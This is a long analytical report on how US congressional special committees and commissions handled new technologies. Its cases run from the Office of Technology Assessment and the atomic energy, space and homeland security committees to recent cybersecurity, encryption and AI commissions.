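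Speaker Paul Ryan avoided the turf problem in 2016 by making committee chairs the members of his task forces. The six task forces wrote an agenda for the next Congress, and the one on national security included the chairs of committees such as Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence, according to the Congressional Institute (2016). This arrangement threatens no one's turf, but it brings in few new people. It works best when leaders want the chairs to agree on a common plan, and less well when the chairs are the obstacle.

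### The Office of Technology Assessment

A majority can also close a body that has existed for decades and has members of both parties on its board. In the 1960s many members of Congress worried that they relied on the executive branch for advice about programs it was asking them to fund. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. That October Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely benefits and harms of new technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

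The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment tried to protect it from party politics. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The director sat on the board without a vote. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or for the minority on their committee, and the board could also start studies, but ordinary members couldn't request them. The office described policy options and their consequences but didn't recommend one.

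Over 23 years the OTA produced about 750 full assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $21 million in 1995. Many members thought its work authoritative, but a full study often took 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, later said that reports too often arrived after Congress had decided.

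Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. The main dispute was over a 1984 study of President Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the program, though it also said the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies. Experts from the program and from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory questioned the study's accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by the OTA's director praised it. Having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on the board didn't settle such arguments, perhaps because Democrats controlled the House for the whole period, which made the office look like part of their establishment.

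Republicans took over both chambers in January 1995 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. The spending bill that reached the House floor that June had no money for the OTA. What followed, as AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported, was unusually messy:

1. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring the funding. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed cutting it to $15 million and moving the work to the Congressional Research Service. The House backed Houghton's version, 228 to 201.
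2. The House then had to vote on adding the amended proposal to the bill, and rejected it, 214 to 213. Democrats accused Republican leaders of ending the vote while two Democrats were still trying to cast theirs.
3. After an uproar, the leaders agreed the next day to cancel the result and vote again. The proposal passed, 220 to 204.

In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 to reject a similar rescue attempt by Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to settle the difference between the House and Senate bills. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House bill, had already promised to fight for closure in conference, and the conferees agreed to it on 27 July. The House and Senate could then only accept or reject the whole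 bill. Clinton vetoed it for an unrelated reason, saying that Congress shouldn't fund itself before finishing other business, but an identical version later became law. The office closed on 29 September, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995).

Closing the OTA saved little. Its $22 million was less than 1% of the $2.4 billion spent on the legislative branch, and about a ninth of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to cut, based on figures in AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Packard argued mainly that other agencies did much the same work, although he admitted that "OTA has done a good job." Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that the General Accounting Office employed auditors rather than scientists and that the Congressional Research Service was already busy. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire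 Warnings From Supporters* reports that Roger Herdman, the OTA's director, said Congress would now get advice reflecting the agendas of the executive branch or private groups.

Later events gave each side some support. Congress asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, for 59 studies in 1997 and 1998, more than double the usual number, but requests returned to normal by 2001 and 2002. The General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office, began its own technology assessments in 2002, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, and had published 16 assessments by early 2020. So another agency could do this work, as Packard had said, but building much capacity for it took more than two decades.

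Reviving the OTA wouldn't require a new law, because Congress never repealed the 1972 act. It would require money, which the House has repeatedly refused:

- In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against giving the Government Accountability Office a similar center, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004).
- Amendments to restart the OTA itself lost by 223 to 179 in 2016, 236 to 191 in 2017 and 217 to 195 in 2018, the last two according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018).
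- When Democrats controlled the House in 2019, they included $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the final law left it out.

The latest bill, from October 2026, would rename the office and require it to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that it was slow. Four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, sponsored it. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he could judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). The bill doesn't specify any funding, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

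### Two climate committees

The House has created two select committees on climate change, both under Speaker Pelosi. Neither had legislative authority, and Republicans let each lapse when they won the majority.

| | Energy Independence and Global Warming | Climate Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | H. Res. 202, March 2007 | H. Res. 6, January 2019 |
| Initial size | 15 members, six proposed by the minority leader | 15 members, six proposed by the minority leader |
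| Legislative authority | None | None |
| Subpoenas | Yes, after consulting the Speaker's office | None of its own; it could ask standing committees |
| Main output | 80 hearings and briefings | A plan of more than 500 pages in 2020 |
| Related laws, all through other committees | 2007 energy law | 2021 infrastructure law and 2022 Inflation Reduction Act |
| Ended | January 2011 | January 2023 |

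Pelosi announced the first select committee on climate change in January 2007, two weeks after becoming Speaker. Her main obstacle was a fellow Democrat, John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. He represented a Michigan district that depended on the car industry, and he had long opposed stricter fuel economy standards. Pelosi said from the start that the new committee would have no legislative authority, but Dingell still objected, calling it "about as useful as a fish with feathers." Other chairs also worried about losing influence over climate policy, including Henry Waxman of Oversight and Government Reform, who supported climate action much more strongly than Dingell.

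Dingell had leverage because he could take the fight to the House floor, where Republicans would have gladly joined in. Fox News reported that he and Pelosi reached a bargain after three weeks. The select committee could hold hearings and recommend legislation but not approve it, and it would expire with that Congress. If it wanted the same witness as a standing committee, the standing committee would go first. The select committee also had to consult Pelosi's office before issuing subpoenas.

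The House's resolution, part of a larger measure funding all the committees, includes only some of these terms. *Providing for the expenses of certain committees of the House of Representatives* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2007) bars the committee from acting on any bill but otherwise gives it the powers of a standing committee. It does not include the limits on witnesses and subpoenas. The committee received about $3.7 million over two years, less than a fifth of Energy and Commerce's $21 million. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, complained that the House had found millions for a committee with "no duties, no responsibilities, no legislative priorities," according to The Washington Times (2007).

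The committee, led by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and Pelosi ally, had to borrow hearing rooms from other committees. Energy and Commerce never lent it one. But a former staffer told Bravender that the committee could hold hearings on anything because it had no jurisdiction. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Markey's staff posted live video of the leak online. Pelosi renewed the committee for a second Congress in November 2008, according to EESI (2008). Waxman took the Energy and Commerce chair from Dingell the same month.

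Markey's former staff credit the select committee with helping to win the fuel economy standards in the 2007 energy law and to prepare for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. Markey and Waxman wrote that bill, which went through Energy and Commerce and passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it. Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat who helped draft it, said of the select committee, "I'm hard-pressed to identify anything it accomplished." Boucher sat on Energy and Commerce, so both he and Markey's staff had reason to credit their own committees. The change of chair probably did more for the 2009 bill than the select committee's hearings did, because it removed the obstacle that Pelosi had created the select committee to get around.

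Before Democrats took back the House in 2019, climate activists occupied Pelosi's office, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected New York Democrat, called for a committee to draft a Green New Deal, a large program of climate and jobs legislation. Frank Pallone, who was about to chair Energy and Commerce, questioned whether the House needed a climate committee at all. Pelosi created one with even weaker powers than the first climate committee and chose Kathy Castor of Florida, a member of Energy and Commerce, to lead it. The House renewed it in January 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 117th Congress (2021-2022)*.

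This committee concentrated on a detailed plan, which its Democratic staff published in June 2020. The plan called for net-zero emissions by 2050 and gave the standing committees hundreds of proposals to work from. Few of the larger ones could pass while Donald Trump was president and Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats took over the White House and the Senate in January 2021, and by the committee's own count more than 300 of its recommendations had become law by the end of 2022. The committee didn't necessarily cause them. The largest measures were clean energy tax credits, which came through the tax-writing committees and depended on a deal in the Senate. Still, preparing a plan before it could pass was a more useful form of delay than the one Brown had predicted.

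Republicans closed these committees for reasons beyond dislike of the subject. In 2010 James Sensenbrenner, the senior Republican on the first one, wanted to keep it and use it to investigate the Obama administration's climate policies. Republican leaders refused. A committee that Pelosi had made a symbol of her priorities was poorly suited to advancing theirs, and the standing committees they now controlled could do the same investigations with more power.

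New majorities prefer to create their own special bodies rather than keep existing ones. In January 2023, as the climate committee lapsed, the House adopted two separate resolutions that set up a select committee on competition with China and a select subcommittee to investigate the federal government (Hudiburg 2023, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)*). A body can also lapse without a change of majority, as the bipartisan AI task force did at the end of 2024, when Republicans kept the House.

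## Which special committees on a new technology wrote the law themselves?

Few special committees have had the power to write a law, but four that did helped create three new federal agencies, each in under ten months. A Senate committee wrote the bill that put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. In 1958 a House committee and a Senate committee revised President Dwight Eisenhower's bill for a space agency, and in 2002 a House committee of party leaders assembled the bill for the Department of Homeland Security. The 1946 committee replaced the executive branch's bill with its own, while the three later committees started from the president's text.

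### Atomic energy: two committees and two bills

A month after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate to study what to do about atomic energy. The Senate agreed on 27 September 1945. The House didn't act because President Harry Truman's allies there wanted to keep the subject in the standing committees, which Democrats controlled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

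The War Department had meanwhile drafted its own bill. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, both Democrats, introduced it on 3 October at the administration's request. The May-Johnson bill would have set up a commission with sweeping powers over atomic research and materials, and the president could have removed its members only in limited circumstances. The bill went straight to the House Military Affairs Committee. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for it, as did the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee approved the bill in November.

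The Senate couldn't agree on which committee should handle atomic energy legislation. Several senators thought sending it to Military Affairs would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a special committee, the Senate's name for a temporary one, and won Vandenberg's support. The Senate created it on 22 October with the power to report bills. Some senators wanted 18 members, but the Senate settled on 11. Vandenberg argued that a large committee would scatter responsibility and that the executive branch would more readily trust a small one with secrets. Supporters of the May-Johnson bill tried to give the chair to a more senior senator, but McMahon got it.

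By then many of the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning against the May-Johnson bill, mainly because of the power it would give the military over research. Some of the best known, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, thought the bill acceptable, but many at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The White House worried that the bill took too much authority away from the president. Shortly after the House committee approved it, Truman privately withdrew his support.

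McMahon's committee began hearings on 27 November and met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On 20 December McMahon introduced a new bill that proposed a commission of civilians whom the president could remove, with a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. The bill's first version reflected the scientists' views, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 1 February Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon, urging Congress to legislate "with utmost speed."

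Groves opposed the new bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the military to keep custody of the weapons. He also wanted the commissioners to be part-time, arguing that more eminent people would then accept the job. According to EBSCO, the committee kept civilian control but amended the bill to give the military ample influence over weapons development. Civilian control won partly because the bill's supporters compromised on what the military cared about most.

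The special committee approved the amended bill unanimously, and the Senate passed it on 1 June 1946. When it reached the House floor on 20 July, supporters of the May-Johnson approach tried and failed to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee for further study. The House then passed it by 256 votes to 79, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Most of the debate was about patents, private business and whether a civilian commission could keep secrets. Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, said many members were "torn between a distaste for the vast dictatorial domestic powers" in the bill and fear for national security without it. House and Senate negotiators changed little, and one House negotiator complained that the senators had never given the House a chance. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, just over nine months after the Senate created the special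 committee.

Congress would probably have passed some law on atomic energy without McMahon's committee, because the president wanted a law and a House standing committee had a bill ready within weeks. The special committee had more effect on the law's contents. It gave opponents of military control a place to write an alternative, and its five months of hearings gave them time to win over the president.

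### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party. All bills mainly about atomic energy, civilian or military, went to this committee. Unlike other permanent joint committees, it could report bills to the House and Senate.

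That power let it avoid most of the usual obstacles between the two chambers:

1. The committee's leaders normally introduced the same bill in the House and the Senate.
2. The committee held one set of hearings and voted as a single body. Ten of the 18 members could approve a bill, even if nearly all the members from one chamber objected.
3. It sent identical reports to both chambers, usually within a few days of each other.
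4. If the chambers still passed different versions, the negotiators who settled the differences came from the joint committee itself.

The Congressional Research Service likens the committee to a one-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber Congress. Only four of the annual bills authorizing the commission's programs needed a formal conference between the House and Senate.

The committee also had information that other members of Congress couldn't get. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he didn't learn how many atomic weapons the military had until after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee averaged about 20 staff members, while the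 1946 law on congressional organization allowed most standing committees ten.

From 1951, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could also intervene before the executive branch acted. The Atomic Energy Commission had to submit some decisions to the committee for 30 days, starting with plans to share secret data with other countries, which gave Congress time to block them. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress couldn't give a new committee the same power today.

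The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the commission to expand its programs. Supporters credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from skeptical admirals. It was most powerful when its members agreed, and they usually did because nearly all of them wanted more nuclear power. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee's first 15 years, thought this "positive sense of mission" was its essence.

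That mission became a liability when the public began to worry about reactor safety. Critics said the commission couldn't both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and in 1974 Congress split it into a regulator and a research agency. The House then gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Some of the joint committee's members wanted to broaden it to cover all energy, but others resisted.

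On 5 August 1977, the House and Senate voted to abolish the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and a law dividing its functions among other committees took effect that September (U.S. Congress, 1977). Having one committee in charge had let Congress legislate quickly, but it had also left critics of nuclear power without a committee of their own for decades. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed a joint intelligence committee on the same model (Roll Call, *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004), but Congress didn't create one.

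### Space: revising the president's bill

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The public reaction surprised Eisenhower, and Democrats saw an opening. George Reedy, an aide to Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson, described the start of their campaign in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), which records the memories of seven participants. He said Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, drove him into the Texas hills to persuade him that space could bring tremendous advances, "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy sent Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October. Johnson had no space committee, so he revived an Armed Services subcommittee that had investigated the Korean War and began hearings on 25 November.

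The Senate created a special committee on space, with Johnson as its chair, on 6 February 1958, according to SpaceRef. The House followed on 5 March with the Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration, which could study the subject and report a bill. Its chair was John McCormack of Massachusetts, the House majority leader. His appointment gave the person responsible for the House schedule a stake in the committee's bill and made it harder for a standing committee's chair to object.

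On the day the House created its select committee, Eisenhower approved a memorandum ordering the Bureau of the Budget to draft a space bill, according to *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age*. The administration proposed a new civilian agency built around the existing National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, whose chief lawyer, Paul Dembling, did much of the drafting. The bill reached Congress in April. The National Archives' *Guide to House Records* credits the select committee with writing the Space Act, but the committee worked from the administration's draft.

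McCormack's committee had six bills before it and held hearings on 17 days from mid-April to mid-May (House Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration, 1958). Eilene Galloway, a specialist at Congress's research service, advised both McCormack and Johnson during their hearings, which probably helped the two committees produce compatible bills.

Eisenhower's bill included a large Space Board to advise the head of the new agency. In one of the main changes to the bill, Congress replaced the board with a National Aeronautics and Space Council of five to nine members to advise the president, which made space policy a matter for the White House and not just for one agency. *Birth of NASA* attributes the changes to the bill mainly to Johnson, McCormack and Styles Bridges of New Hampshire, the senior Republican on the Senate committee.

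Participants disagreed about how much Congress had led. Reedy called the Space Act one of three or four major laws in the century that began with Congress rather than the president. He remembered Eisenhower and the Pentagon as reluctant to support civilian exploration, and said the president's bill kept the agency as close to military control as possible. But Reedy worked for Johnson and was speaking 34 years later. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, emphasized that the law blended the needs of the administration, the Defense Department and scientists. The dates support part of each account. Johnson's hearings began more than three months before Eisenhower ordered a bill, but the president's draft was ready before the House committee heard its first witness.

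Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958, creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). That was less than five months after the House created its select committee and less than ten months after Sputnik's launch.

The House had already voted, on 21 July, to replace the select committee with a standing Committee on Science and Astronautics, the first new standing committee since Congress reorganized its committees in 1946. The Senate created its own space committee three days later, according to the National Archives' *Congress and the Early Exploration of Space*. The House committee began work in January 1959 and oversaw NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Bureau of Standards and scientific research in general. It is now the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Unlike the atomic energy committee, it had to share power with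 a separate Senate committee, and its wider remit gave it a purpose beyond promoting one technology.

### Homeland security: assembling other committees' work

The 2002 case concerned government organization more than a new technology, but it used a similar design. Representative Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, had proposed a homeland security agency in March 2001, six months before the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush opposed creating a department until June 2002. On 19 June, the House agreed without objection to set up a select committee to prepare the bill, according to *House Approves Special Committee to Oversee Creation of Department of Homeland Security* (Office of Congressman David Dreier, 2002).

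Majority Leader Dick Armey chaired the committee of nine party leaders. The leadership had already picked the week in July for the floor vote, and the 12 standing committees had until 12 July to submit recommendations. Rules Committee Chairman Dreier compared the arrangement to a conference committee.

Some Democrats thought the plan for the Select Committee on Homeland Security was too fast and too narrow. Steny Hoyer of Maryland calculated that the standing committees would have about nine working days to reorganize agencies with more than 160,000 employees. Alcee Hastings of Florida counted 33 subcommittees with a legitimate claim and called the job "an awesome task for nine mere mortals," according to the Congressional Record's *Establishing the Select Committee on Homeland Security* (2002).

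The standing committees then disagreed, as the leadership had expected. On 11 July the Government Reform Committee adopted 35 amendments that quadrupled the length of the president's bill, according to the committee's *Government Reform Committee Markup of H.R. 5005* (2002). The committee voted to put the Coast Guard, the disaster relief agency, the immigration service and the Secret Service in the new department. The same day, other committees voted to keep all or parts of those agencies out, as MarineLink's *Members of House Select Committee on Homeland Security* reported.

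The select committee heard from the chairs of most of these committees and settled the disputes on 19 July. The votes listed in the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002) show how closely the majority leadership controlled the result. Two Republicans helped Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, win a 6–3 vote on an amendment about when the department would take over airport security. One of them, J. C. Watts of Oklahoma, then asked for a second vote, and the amendment lost 5–4. But Armey and the majority whip, Tom DeLay, lost 7–2 on an amendment creating a Homeland Security Council. The committee approved the bill 5–4, with every Democrat opposed.

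On 26 July, just over five weeks after creating the select committee, the House adopted an amendment by one of its members, Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, by 318 to 110, and then passed the bill by 295 to 132. The Senate spent September and October on the bill without finishing it. After the November elections the House passed a new compromise text, 299 to 121, under a closed rule. Gressle (2003), in *Homeland Security Act of 2002*, found no record that any committee had considered this text. The Senate passed it 90 to 9, and Bush signed it on 25 November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security*, he largely got what he wanted.

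The select committee therefore solved the House's problem of 12 competing committees, but it didn't write the final law. It closed once the bill became law, and in 2003 the House set up a second, temporary committee to oversee the new department. That committee became permanent on 4 January 2005, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Committee History*.

### What the three cases share

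| | Atomic energy | Space | Homeland security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Atomic bombs, August 1945 | Sputnik, October 1957 | Attacks of September 2001 |
| Special committee created | October 1945 (Senate) | February 1958 (Senate), March 1958 (House) | June 2002 (House) |
| Chair | First-term senator | Majority leader in each chamber | House majority leader |
| Starting text | The committee's own | The president's | The president's |
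| Law signed | August 1946 | July 1958 | November 2002 |
| Time from committee to law | 9 months | Under 5 months from the House committee | 5 months |
| New agency | Atomic Energy Commission | NASA | Department of Homeland Security |
| Permanent committee that followed | Joint committee, 1946 | House and Senate committees, 1958 | House committee, 2005 |

All of these committees had legislative authority and worked soon after an event that alarmed the country. Each president supported the bill by the time it passed, although none had wanted that version at first. Truman switched bills, Eisenhower accepted a stronger role for the White House, and Bush dropped his opposition to a department. These events probably helped change their minds, so the president's support can't count as a separate cause.

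Party leaders ran the committees in 1958 and 2002, but not in 1946, when a first-term senator succeeded with the help of a prominent Republican. The president's party didn't need to control both chambers either. Eisenhower, a Republican, faced a Democratic Congress in 1958, and Democrats held the Senate for most of the 2002 debate.

Three successes can't show which of these conditions mattered most. Legislative authority may seem to matter more than it does, because leaders tend to grant it when they have already decided to pass a bill. Armey's committee is the clearest example, since it existed to finish one bill by a set date. The two climate committees lacked legislative authority, but no single shock prompted them either, so they don't provide a clean comparison.

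Two standing committees offer a better test of whether a special committee is needed. In 1945 the House Military Affairs Committee approved an atomic energy bill within weeks. After the 2001 attacks the Judiciary Committee quickly produced the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers and soon became law. A shock and a willing president can thus be enough to produce a bill quickly without a special committee. A special committee adds a way around a dispute over jurisdiction, or a chance for a different group of members to write the bill.

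The type of law may matter too. Each of these laws mainly created a government agency, which gave the committees a concrete task with an obvious end. The Atomic Energy Act's rules on patents and ownership, which affected private business, provoked some of the sharpest arguments in the House. But no company was running a nuclear power plant in 1946 or had launched a satellite in 1958, so the committees were writing rules before there was a large commercial industry to defend its interests.

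## What followed when a special body could only recommend?

Four special bodies without legislative authority worked on cybersecurity, encryption and AI between 2011 and 2021, with very different results.

| | Cybersecurity Task Force | Encryption Working Group | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | House Republican leaders, 2011 | Leaders of two House committees, 2016 | Congress, in the NDAA for fiscal 2019 | Congress, in the NDAA for fiscal 2019 |
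| Members | 12 House Republicans | 12 House members, six from each party | Four legislators, four executive branch leaders, six outside experts | 15 commissioners, none of them in Congress |
| Main report | October 2011 | December 2016 | March 2020 | March 2021 |
| Recommendations | Proposals in four areas | Four observations and a list of questions | 82 | Several batches, then dozens in the final report |
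| What followed | An information-sharing law in 2015 | No encryption law | 25 recommendations in the next NDAA | 19 in the same NDAA, and more later |

### A task force that left the bills to the committees

In May 2011 the Obama White House sent Congress a cybersecurity proposal, while Senate Democrats worked on a single comprehensive bill. House Republicans had no common position, and at least nine House committees had a significant claim to the subject. Speaker John Boehner and Majority Leader Eric Cantor appointed a task force of 12 Republicans, according to Government Technology's *Cybersecurity Task Force Finalized*. Mac Thornberry, who had proposed a homeland security agency ten years earlier, led the task force, which included a representative of each of the nine committees.

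The House Republican Cybersecurity Task Force reported in October, just over three months after the leadership formed it. Its members doubted that the government could regulate companies' security directly, because threats change faster than rules. They preferred voluntary incentives, with limited regulation for industries that already had regulators, such as nuclear power.

The task force's most important proposal was about sharing information. Companies see attacks on their own networks and intelligence agencies know about the attackers, but legal risks discouraged companies from pooling what they knew. The task force wanted a clearinghouse outside the government where companies and agencies could share warnings in real time. Participating companies would get some protection from lawsuits and possibly an antitrust exemption. The clearinghouse would remove Americans' sensitive personal details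 before passing anything to the government.

The task force left the standing committees to write all these bills and advised against a single large bill. Insurance Journal (2011) read this as a rejection of the Senate Democrats' approach. Nextgov's *House GOP Cyber Task Force Touts Industry Leadership* (2011) criticized the report for containing little about emerging technologies but credited Thornberry with bringing together members whose committees had competing interests. This was easier because he did not ask any chair to give up a bill.

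In April 2012 the House passed four cyber bills in one week. The main one, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, came from the Intelligence Committee's Republican chair, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger. It passed 248 to 168. The White House threatened a veto, partly because it thought the bill did too little to protect personal information, which the task force had also wanted to protect. The Senate never voted on the bill. Its own comprehensive bill failed that August, when only 52 senators voted to end debate.

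The House passed the sharing bill again in April 2013, 288 to 127. Two months later, Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance made it much harder to win support for the bill. In spring 2015 the House passed two new sharing bills. That June the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal workers, and in October the Senate passed its own sharing bill, 74 to 21. Congressional leaders put a negotiated version, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, into the year-end spending package, which President Obama signed on 18 December.

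The law included much of what the task force had proposed: protection from lawsuits, an antitrust exemption and a duty to remove unrelated personal information. But Congress never set up the independent clearinghouse, and companies share their warnings with the government through the Department of Homeland Security. The task force probably helped most at the start, by giving House Republicans a common position and dividing the work among nine committees. It could not make the Senate act, and the Senate more likely did so because of the 2015 theft and three more years of bargaining.

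### A working group that agreed on what not to do

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get data from an iPhone connected to a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple resisted, and the FBI found another way to pursue the data, so the case never settled whether the government could force a company to break its own security. In March the chairs and senior Democrats of the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee set up a joint working group, according to Benton's *House Encryption Working Group Year-End Report*. All four belonged to the group, so both committees' leaders had a stake in its conclusions.

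The group spent six months meeting companies, police forces, intelligence agencies, academics and civil liberties groups. Ten of its 12 members signed the House Encryption Working Group's *Encryption Working Group Year-End Report* (2016), which made four observations:

- "Any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest."
- Encryption is available worldwide, so an American mandate would push customers toward foreign products without stopping criminals.
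- The FBI, local police and intelligence agencies face different problems, so no single solution will work for all of them.
- Congress should encourage police and technology companies to cooperate. Companies complained that police requests were often technically deficient or went to the wrong company, while police complained of delays and silence.

The signers left the next Congress a list of questions, including whether police should be allowed to exploit existing security flaws and whether the Fifth Amendment protects a suspect who refuses to unlock a phone. They drafted no bill, and Congress passed no law on police access to encrypted data in the years that followed. In 2018 it passed the CLOUD Act, which dealt with access to data stored abroad, another problem the group had raised. But a Supreme Court case between Microsoft and the government influenced that law more than the working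 group did.

The lack of an encryption law isn't clearly a failure, because the signers' main advice was that Congress should not weaken encryption. A tally of enacted recommendations would leave this out, though the signers may not deserve much credit, since Congress had already declined for decades before 2016 to require weaker encryption. Their more modest ideas, such as authorizing a Justice Department center that helps police with technical problems, could have gone into a bill, but the group left that work to the committees.

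### Two commissions and one defense bill

Congress created the two commissions in different sections of the NDAA for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. According to *Senate Hearing 116-458*, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's assignment was to study strategies for defending the country against cyberattacks. The commission took its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies against the Soviet Union.

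Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, led the commission. Its other two legislators were Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat. In *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, their testimony to the Senate, King, Gallagher and Inglis (2020) called Congress the commission's "customer" and said the commission had met 30 times, on nearly every Monday that Congress was in session for over a year. The commission published 82 recommendations on 11 March 2020, turned them into 54 legislative proposals and sent these to the relevant committees.

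The commission's best-known proposal was a national cyber director, a White House official whom the Senate would confirm. It took less than ten months to become law:

1. The commission recommended the position in March 2020 and drafted the text.
2. The proposal entered the House as a separate bill, H.R. 7331, and the House also put it into its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2021.
3. The Senate's version ordered only an independent assessment of the idea.
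4. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who wasn't on the commission, worked to win over the Senate, and House and Senate negotiators kept the position in the final bill.
5. Trump vetoed the NDAA for unrelated reasons. The House overrode him, and the Senate did the same on 1 January 2021, by 81 to 13.

In all, the NDAA included 27 provisions based on 25 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021).

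Having sitting members made the first steps much easier, because the commission's four legislators could introduce proposals themselves, while an outside expert can only ask a member to do so. FCW (2020) reported that they filed dozens of amendments to the NDAA. They could bargain over these with colleagues in both parties and both chambers, and because they had spent a year working out the compromises, they could explain why each proposal was written as it was.

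Ready-made legislative text saved work for committee staff, who have little time to turn a general recommendation into legal language, which has to name an agency, define its powers and fit existing law. Writing a draft also forces commissioners to settle details that a report can leave vague. King and his colleagues told senators that the Armed Services Committee's staff had edited and improved the commission's military proposals, a much smaller job than writing them.

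The NDAA gets around most of the obstacles that stop ordinary bills. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, so majority leaders have to find time for it. The Armed Services committees can include a proposal in the text they write, so it doesn't need its own special rule or its own 60 votes in the Senate. Members of other committees can still object to provisions in their areas, but they would be contesting a bill that most of Congress wants to pass. The House Republicans' China task force used the NDAA in the same way.

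The AI commission also relied on the NDAA, but it had no sitting members of Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired its 15 commissioners, who came from industry, universities and government. Langevin and Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had worked together to establish the commission and sponsored provisions based on its reports, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Both sat on the House Armed Services Committee. A commission can therefore do without sitting members if members of the relevant committee sponsor its proposals.

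The AI commission also timed its work to suit Congress. It started in spring 2019, published an initial report that July and then issued recommendations in batches before its final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of legislative language. According to a spokesperson quoted in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), lawmakers put 19 recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal 2021, ranging from testing recruits' computational thinking to funding non-defense AI research.

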